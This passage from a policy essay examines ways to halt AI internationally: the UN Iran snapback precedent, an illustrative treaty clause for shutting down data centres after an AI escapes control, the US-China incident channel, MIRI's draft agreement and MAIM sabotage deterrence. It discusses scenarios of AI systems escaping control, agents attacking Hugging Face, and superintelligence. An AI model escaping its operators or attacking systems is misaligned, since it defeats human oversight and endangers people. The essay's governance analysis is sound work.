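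The American argument follows the wording closely, but it would let a state abandon its own obligations and keep the power to punish another party for violations. NIAC's *13 of 15 UNSC Members Reject US Snapback Attempt*, from an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, quotes the State Department's Iran envoy, Brian Hook, as saying "we don't need anyone's permission". In practice, the United States did need other states to agree. The Council's president declined to act on the notification, and the Council never voted. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

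### The European trigger in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired. France said Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, so the three had waited about six years. They probably hesitated because the snapback was all or nothing. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A power this drastic may go unused while violations build up, which would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement.

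During the 30 days, the three states offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but the three states wanted more concrete steps.

On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short, so no permanent member needed the reversed veto to block it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms by six months failed by the same margin.

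The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They include an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). The UN's permanent staff put the old sanctions list back online, and the European Union restored its own sanctions two days later.

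Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In March 2026, he argued that the three European states had lost the right to use it through their own "chronic violations" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Another objection, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), was that the process had to start with the deal's own dispute procedure. Russia and China also say that the resolution expired in October 2025, ending all the sanctions. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

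The same clause therefore failed in 2020 and largely worked in 2025. Its text required only one state's notification, but in practice the power also depended on wider support. Most governments and the UN's staff accepted the second notification but not the first.

### Enforcement since September 2025

The drafters reversed the veto only for the decision to restore sanctions. Enforcing the sanctions requires a committee of Council members to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations, and the Council's ordinary rules still apply to both.

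| Step | What it needs | Who can block it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the process | Notification by one participant state | Nobody, if others accept its standing | Three states notified the Council |
| Keep the sanctions lifted | Nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Only four members voted for it |
| Choose the committee's chair | Agreement within the Council | Any member | No chair by September 2026 |
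| Appoint the experts | Consensus | Any member | Russia and China rejected eight candidates |
| Renew the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Russia and China vetoed it |

The last veto, on 17 September 2026, blocked a one-year extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members had voted for. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee could not work without a chair. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the panel had never started work because the Council could not agree on the panel's members. The dispute also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees for at least eight months. Russia and China could not stop the Council from meeting about Iran, because the veto does not apply to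 procedural decisions such as those about its agenda.

It is hard to say how well other countries are complying, because the experts who would have investigated were never appointed. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the US government has accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in breach of the arms embargo. No independent body has published a check of that claim. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* reported that in June eight governments, including France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, called on every UN member to apply the sanctions. The European Union and the United States would probably have imposed many of the same restrictions without the UN.

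The sanctions have not restored inspections either. The IAEA's director general told the Council in October 2026 that Iran had still not given inspectors the access they needed to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant. War explains much of this. The agency withdrew its inspectors after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Inspections later resumed, but a second round of strikes in February 2026 stopped them.

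A reversed default can prevent a holdout from blocking a decision, but it can't force the holdout to comply. China could ignore an order to halt AI, as it ignores the sanctions, and leave its data centres running. The exception would be a system in which the machines stop unless someone acts, such as one with chip licences that lapse without renewal. An AI agreement should also appoint its inspectors in advance and keep them in place by default, so that nobody can remove them by refusing to renew their mandate.

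### An AI clause on the same pattern

The snapback gave diplomats 30 days to negotiate, a delay that mattered little because sanctions take months or years to have much effect. But an AI system that had escaped its operator's control could spread a long way in 30 days, so an AI clause would have to shut the machines down first and let the parties negotiate afterwards.

The following clause is only an illustration. It assumes five "trigger states", each with the power to start a halt.

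1. The annex names the trigger states. A state keeps this status until its written withdrawal from the agreement takes effect, even if others accuse it of a breach.
2. A trigger state that believes an AI system has escaped control may notify the secretariat and submit its evidence. The secretariat must record the time and inform all parties within an hour. It may not reject the notification.
3. Within six hours of the notification, every party must stop AI systems in all registered data centres on its territory. This includes the notifying state.
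4. The halt ends after 72 hours unless at least three trigger states vote to extend it. It ends earlier if the notifying state withdraws its notification or four trigger states vote to end it.
5. If the halt ends without an extension, the notifying state may not start another for 90 days.
6. Inspectors already in post verify the halt. They stay in post unless four trigger states vote to replace them.

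The first two points would have settled the 2020 dispute. The United States would have lost its power to trigger the snapback on the day its withdrawal took effect, and no official would have had to judge whether its notification counted. The same two points would also rule out Russia's argument that a state can forfeit the power through its own violations. A state that was breaking the AI agreement could therefore still start a halt, which is a drawback but probably better than arguing during an emergency about whether that state had the right to start one.

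The fourth point departs from Resolution 2231 by letting one government start a halt but requiring three to continue it. Under the resolution, restored UN sanctions have no end date, and any permanent member can veto lifting them. If an AI agreement copied this, one government could switch off everyone's AI and keep it off.

Suppose a trigger state misreads a developer's records and reports an escape that never happened. If it finds the mistake after 20 hours and withdraws its notification, the other parties can restart their systems that day. If it refuses to admit the mistake, the halt still ends after 72 hours unless two other governments are also convinced that an escape occurred. In the earlier example of five governments judging independently, at least one would act on 23 per cent of false alarms. Ten false alarms a year would cause two or three halts, or roughly a week without AI.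 That would be expensive, and could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the systems.

A government could also trigger a halt in bad faith, perhaps to interrupt a rival's training run or gain leverage in a trade dispute. It would have to stop its own systems too, whereas the states that restored sanctions on Iran did not have to sanction themselves. But the losses would be unequal, since the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. The 90-day limit would allow a single government about four halts a year, for a total of 12 days without AI. The other four governments could shorten each halt if they all agreed that the alarm was false.

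Three allied governments would be much harder to stop, because one could start a halt and all three could keep extending it. To prevent this, the agreement could require both the United States and China to vote for any extension. But if the dangerous system were Chinese, China could end the halt after three days by withholding its vote, and the United States could do the same for an American system. A longer first halt would give governments more time to deal with a real escape, but it would also make a halt triggered in bad faith more damaging.

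Russia and China voted for the reversed veto in 2015, when it could restore sanctions only on Iran. Resolution 2231 states that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. Russia and China have since seen other countries restore the sanctions over their objections, and they may be more reluctant to accept a similar clause that could shut down their own data centres.

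## The United States and China: an incident channel and a proposed halt

A clause that could shut down American and Chinese data centres would need both governments' consent. The two countries together host about 82 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to shut anything down. MIRI has drafted a much stronger agreement, under which the two governments would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs.

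### The incident channel

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. The two accounts are nearly identical on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, a White House fact sheet. The Chinese account appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

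| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Who sits at each end | No office named | No office named |
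| Duty to report, answer or shut down | None | None |

President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the two terms probably cover the same systems. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has come closest to defining an incident. Before the summit, he said the two sides had discussed how to communicate about risks such as AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. On 10 November, he said in New York that the channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. Neither description makes clear whether a government would have to report an accident with its own military or intelligence systems, the kind it would be least willing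 to admit.

Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. That could help in an emergency, because governments that test models in similar ways would more easily agree on what a worrying result means.

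Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Press reports of the meeting don't name the officials who would run the channel or describe what would make them use it. Three days before the meeting, the United States had issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

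An agreement about warnings can include a duty to act. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The AI texts contain no such duty and don't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

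### Why both governments stopped at a warning

Before the September summit, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American AI to China.

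His administration also objects to global rules in principle. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

China's government is more open to international rules than the United States is. In July 2025, it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But it also wants AI to spread faster. A government plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 90 per cent take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. Chinese officials say American chip controls are an attempt to hold back their country's development, and they would make the same complaint about a halt that left China permanently behind.

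The size of the American lead therefore affects how willing each side would be to halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate of about seven months, roughly half of what Trump claims. If the shorter figure is right, the United States has less to lose from a halt than Trump believes, but China might be less willing to accept one because it could hope to catch up soon.

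### What Beijing could switch off

If a serious warning came through the channel, each government would have to use its domestic powers. China's are broader than the United States'. Its Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, the national cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a region to protect national security or deal with a major emergency. Under rules issued in 2023, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

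The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, not to models a company uses only for its own research. This gap matters less in China than it would in the United States, because no Chinese court is likely to overrule the Communist Party's leaders. State-owned telecoms companies run many of the data centres, and private owners such as Alibaba and Tencent need good relations with officials to stay in business. An order from the top leadership could probably stop the large sites within hours.

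Competing Chinese companies have already switched off part of their AI services at the same time. In June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the hours of the national university entrance exams, so that students could not photograph the questions and ask for answers. It is unclear whether regulators ordered this. The companies had plenty of notice and gave up only one feature for a few days, so this is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a full shutdown.

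Beijing's ban on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 was a harder test. Like AI data centres, bitcoin mining operations use warehouses full of specialised computers that need a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June 2021 to almost nothing in July. By September it was back above a fifth, and the researchers suspected that many miners had carried on secretly and disguised their location. A large AI data centre would be harder to hide than a mining operation, but owners of smuggled Nvidia chips already have a reason to conceal them.

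Chinese companies also run models in data centres abroad. Beijing could order a company to stop running them, but if the company disobeyed, Beijing would need the host government's help.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The team wants to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It thinks a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

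The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

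Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the upper limit. The limit is therefore lower than what leading developers were already using a year before the draft was published. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Technical staff could authorise exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

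To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the other parties. Each state would have 120 days to find its chips, move them into such facilities and submit a register with their serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed they had been destroyed.

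The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision the draft uses, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week:

10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take them a hundred times as long, or two years, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run. The draft also counts separate machines as one cluster if fast connections link them.

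States would not have to trust one another's registers, because their intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using satellite images, electricity consumption, sales records and informants. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the declared chips, because today's chips have no reliable built-in way to verify how they are being used.

The draft also bans some research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations.

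A state that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If it persisted, others could take "protective actions", which might include disabling its chips. Scher and colleagues point out that concentrating the chips in known buildings would make them easier to disable.

### Who could order what

The draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China as members, could admit more, and would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would handle the registers, inspections and training limits. The Council would appoint that body's director-general for four years.

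| Action | Who could order it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors together | Either country's inspectors |
| Pause a run or a class of runs | Technical Body | Either Council member |
| Change the training limits for 30 days | Director-general, if delay would be a security risk | Possibly either Council member |
| Make that change last longer | Council | Either Council member |
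| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Council | Apparently either Council member |
| Shut down models already in use | Each state, on its own territory | That state |

The draft's nearest equivalent to an emergency switch is the Technical Body's power to pause training if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. But each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the country hosting the training could cancel the pause. The draft lets the director-general's emergency changes stand for 30 days without the Council's approval, but does not clearly exempt them from the veto. Negotiators would need to settle this, because guaranteeing the 30 days would make the director-general far more powerful.

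Inspections have a similar problem. The Council must approve short-notice inspections by consensus, so as the article on the Council is worded, China could block an inspection in China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No state has ever requested one, so the procedure is untested, but an AI agreement would be stronger with the same rule.

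With two members, the Council could at least decide quickly. If the assumptions in the earlier example of shared control over chips hold, two governments would both agree to a new restriction in 81 per cent of real emergencies, while five governments with a veto each would all agree in 59 per cent. Scher and colleagues also prefer to limit the number of states whose consent is needed, but every country outside the Council would then live under rules it could not change.

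The agreement would do little about a dangerous model that had already finished training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that stopping such a model would also require controls on its use, which would be more intrusive, and they argue for acting before anyone trains one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were already trained, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them. But in such a case officials could use the register to identify which buildings to close, and inspectors on site could confirm to other governments that the chips were off.

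### Containing countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both the United States and China stopped but did nothing about other countries, developers elsewhere might reach the same point in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to bring in the remaining states or prevent them from developing advanced AI.

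Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the two countries could do this. They expect most governments would join once the danger was understood, and the coalition could offer hesitant ones security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. Those that still refused would face sanctions and could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Because so few companies make these chips, a refusing state would struggle to build its own supply.

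This is plausible for future chips, but it requires help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Washington has a lot of influence over all four, and they would have less reason to fear Chinese retaliation. The Dutch would probably still want compensation for ASML's lost sales.

Chips that other countries already have are a bigger weakness. If about 18 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are outside the United States and China, other countries have roughly 3.6 million. A state with only 10,000 of them, running at half their peak speed, could exceed the draft's upper limit in a little over two days:

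10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 202,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

A model of that size would be well behind the frontier. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly eight months on the same chips, which would give foreign intelligence agencies a much better chance to notice it. A holdout with 100,000 chips could finish that larger run in about three weeks. An export ban alone would not contain a country that already had a large data centre, such as the one G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The coalition would have to persuade or compel that country to declare its chips.

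### Political will, better algorithms and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan. They argue that leaders would be worried enough if they believed there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. They also propose starting with measures that build trust and make AI development more transparent, and adding restrictions as political support grows. The September channel and dialogue would fit an early stage of that plan. But later stages would require far greater sacrifices, and a government that agrees to exchange warnings has not shown that it would give up training its best models.

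The evidence for the 10 per cent figure is also weaker than the argument requires. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Most gave a lower chance, and leaders can easily find an expert who agrees with them. A frightening incident would probably do more to change leaders' minds than another survey.

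Progress in algorithms is a harder problem because it would continue even if every government obeyed the limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need about a third as many operations as the year before to train a model of a given ability. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

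This is why the draft restricts research. The restrictions might slow the gains considerably, because large companies could no longer pay thousands of people to look for them. But inspectors can't detect a mathematician's useful idea the way they can count chips. A single discovery can also matter a lot. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power required about sevenfold, according to another estimate the paper cites. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might not survive if somebody found an entirely different way to build powerful AI with few chips.

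The same measures could help a government abuse its power. All the large computing sites would be in a few known places, and the government would have a list of leading researchers and access to companies' training data. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligent system that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some research. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared international control as safeguards.

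That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the danger it is meant to prevent might not arise for decades. Other countries would have reason to object because American and Chinese inspectors could stop a training run in France or India, while French and Indian inspectors would have no such right in the United States or China. The two Council members could also approve exceptions for their own projects if neither vetoed the other's. Admitting more members would reduce the risk of such deals but slow decisions.

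### How a halt would end

Governments may be reluctant to start a halt if they don't know how it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with years of success solving safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI cautiously. They leave the details open. If the Council decided by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the danger had passed, perhaps because its own industry had fallen behind.

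Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked for a better model in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None listed achievements that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members don't accept its withdrawal as valid.

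Finke argues that an exit condition should reflect whether AI has become safe, and that states should be able to check it and still feel free to change their minds. No simple condition meets all three requirements. A fixed end date is easy to check but is unrelated to safety, and developers would spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the halt were set to end after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one.

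Finke therefore recommends an agreement with these terms:

1. The limits on training apply for five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation works out what would have to be true before governments could safely raise the limits. Its conditions must deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.
3. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
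4. A party may leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

This would give governments a deadline for deciding, and they would not have to define safe AI before anyone knew how. But the plan seems to make it easy for one government to end the halt. The halt would presumably lapse unless the parties agreed to extend it, so a government that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next stage. Applying the same rule to extensions would stop one government from ending the halt by itself.

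Finke bases the four-month notice period on the danger that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to compete and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large site so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice on the day building began would be free to respond by the time the site was ready. If no such outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A member that already has chips and data centres, however, could prepare during the notice period and start training on the day it expired. The other members would have four months to change its mind or prepare to follow.

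MIRI's draft also has an article on withdrawal, but only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so the remaining members would be entitled to treat a departing state's data centres as illegal. This would discourage withdrawal, but it might also discourage governments from joining, since they could not easily regain their freedom.

### When a state would comply

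A simple test shows how these considerations fit together. A state complies if:

*H* + *P* > *C* + *A*

*H* is the harm to a country that its own compliance would prevent, and *P* is the penalty it would suffer for defecting. *C* is the cost of stopping its AI, and *A* is the advantage it would gain by keeping its AI running while others stopped theirs. The values below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and aren't estimates for any real country.

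| Situation | *H* | *P* | *C* | *A* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Defects (10 < 12) |
| Penalty of 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Complies (13 > 12) |
| Another large holdout, penalty of 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Defects (5 < 12) |
| Another large holdout, penalty of 11 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 8 | Complies (13 > 12) |

With no penalty, the state defects even though it believes in the danger, because it would lose 12 by stopping and avert only 10 in harm. Any penalty above 2 changes its decision. If another large country keeps running its AI, most of the danger remains whatever this state does, so the harm it can avert falls to 2 and the penalty must exceed 10. One large holdout could therefore cause others to leave, and each departure would make the next more likely. This is a good reason to have both the United States and China in the agreement from the start, even if that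 means giving each a veto.

The penalty needed also depends on how likely inspectors are to detect a violation. If they detected only half of all violations, deterring a state that cared only about the average outcome would take a penalty above 4 instead of 2, or above 20 instead of 10 with another holdout. Inspections and penalties can partly replace each other, which helps if governments refuse thorough inspections but can agree on severe sanctions.

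Beliefs about the danger matter at least as much. If the state in the first row put the harm at 20, it would comply without any penalty. If it put the harm at 1, it would need a penalty above 11 even if everyone else complied. MIRI's case depends on leaders becoming convinced that *H* is enormous. Trump's remarks about keeping the American lead suggest that he sees a small *H* and a large *A*. If so, any penalty China could impose would probably fail to persuade him.

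It is also unclear what penalties the two countries have left to threaten. The United States already withholds the best chips from China and has now restricted renting them abroad. China could stop exporting minerals that American industry needs. It had suspended its 2024 ban on gallium and some other exports to the United States, but only until late November 2026. A sanction already in force for other reasons adds nothing to *P*. Each government could instead offer to lift some of its existing restrictions while the other complied with the halt, so that defecting would bring them back.

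## Threatened sabotage as a substitute for agreement

A government that had run out of sanctions could still threaten to disable a rival's AI by force. MIRI's draft allows such attacks only against a state that keeps breaking the agreement. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without an agreement. The three Americans called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A later proposal adds an international body and a collective off-switch to the threat.

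### The case for deterrence

The argument for MAIM runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. It might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
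4. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
5. They are able to, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, poorly protected companies and a fragile supply chain.
6. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. The last resort would be attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see what the data centres are doing.

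Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as partly a forecast that great powers, fearing for their survival, will attack rivals' AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three men's summary for general readers in TIME, predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime". If this is right, states will threaten each other's AI anyway, and can only choose whether to organise those threats.

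MAIM only loosely resembles Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction discouraged each side from attacking first, because the other could always strike back. Under MAIM, governments have to be ready to attack first, before a rival's project succeeds. The TIME article says a destabilising project should "provoke retaliation", but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, says that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The fear of sabotage could deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

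Threatened sabotage avoids the holdout problem because no state has to consent. But no one has the authority to trigger a shutdown. Each state capable of sabotage decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and only fear of the consequences keeps it from acting alone.

### Red lines and poor visibility

To deter a project, a government has to say what it will not tolerate and be able to detect it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that this leaves almost no margin, because AI that can do the research alone might reach superintelligence before a rival has noticed and responded. Developers also automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line. Drawing the line earlier is difficult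 because a model trained to be good at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American grid. That example is of limited help because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research, a much harder thing to detect than a national blackout.

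In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what a rival can see. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm is hard to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently cost far less than American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Spies who watched only the hardware could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer was only expanding a cloud service.

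Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid the circularity by threatening something unrelated to AI until its rival opened its data centres, but that would be blackmail, which states usually resist. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a doctrine of attacking on suspicion makes mistaken observations more dangerous.

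These objections apply to both rivalry and loss of control. A government that can't tell whether its rival is about to dominate it also can't tell whether the rival is about to lose control of an AI system. Loss of control may be harder to foresee, since the developer itself might not know it is coming.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of physical sabotage by software, and Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners and equipment. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both carried on somewhat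 more slowly.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that military force would do better. With two colleagues, he argued in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Both could be right for now, since an attacker might be able to destroy a few of the biggest sites but not all the smaller ones a determined government could use instead.

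Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delay is still worthwhile. A rival that had to protect its data centres would have less money and time for research, and if it refused every request to negotiate, others would learn something about its intentions. A delay might be enough for a country that only wants to avoid falling behind, but it helps a country that fears loss of control much less unless researchers use the time to make AI safer. Sabotage is also of little use once a dangerous system has copied itself elsewhere.

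*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes MAIM from a race because both sides would slow down. But if companies made their AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them, which the paper calls a "dangerously unstable situation". Barnett and Scher point out that for MAIM to work, security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but poor enough to let rival governments in. A company is unlikely to aim for that level of security deliberately.

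### Striking first

If Washington believes that Beijing would attack any American project close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack Chinese capabilities first. Beijing, knowing this, has a reason to act even sooner. Arnold attributes this spiral to uncertainty, since it could draw both governments into a war that neither wants. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes his earlier warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that the threat of attack would deter AI progress, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack.

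The pressure to strike first comes almost entirely from rivalry. If two governments feared only that an AI system would escape human control, neither would gain by crippling the other's defences, and each would want the other to be able to shut the system down. But an attack motivated only by that fear could still start a war, because the target might not believe that this was the motive.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM's warnings and gradual steps, countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war. Writing in September 2025, they compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which had included strikes that June. Inspectors have since been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, which suggests that an attack can leave the attacker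 knowing less about a programme than before. A war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, began in February 2026.

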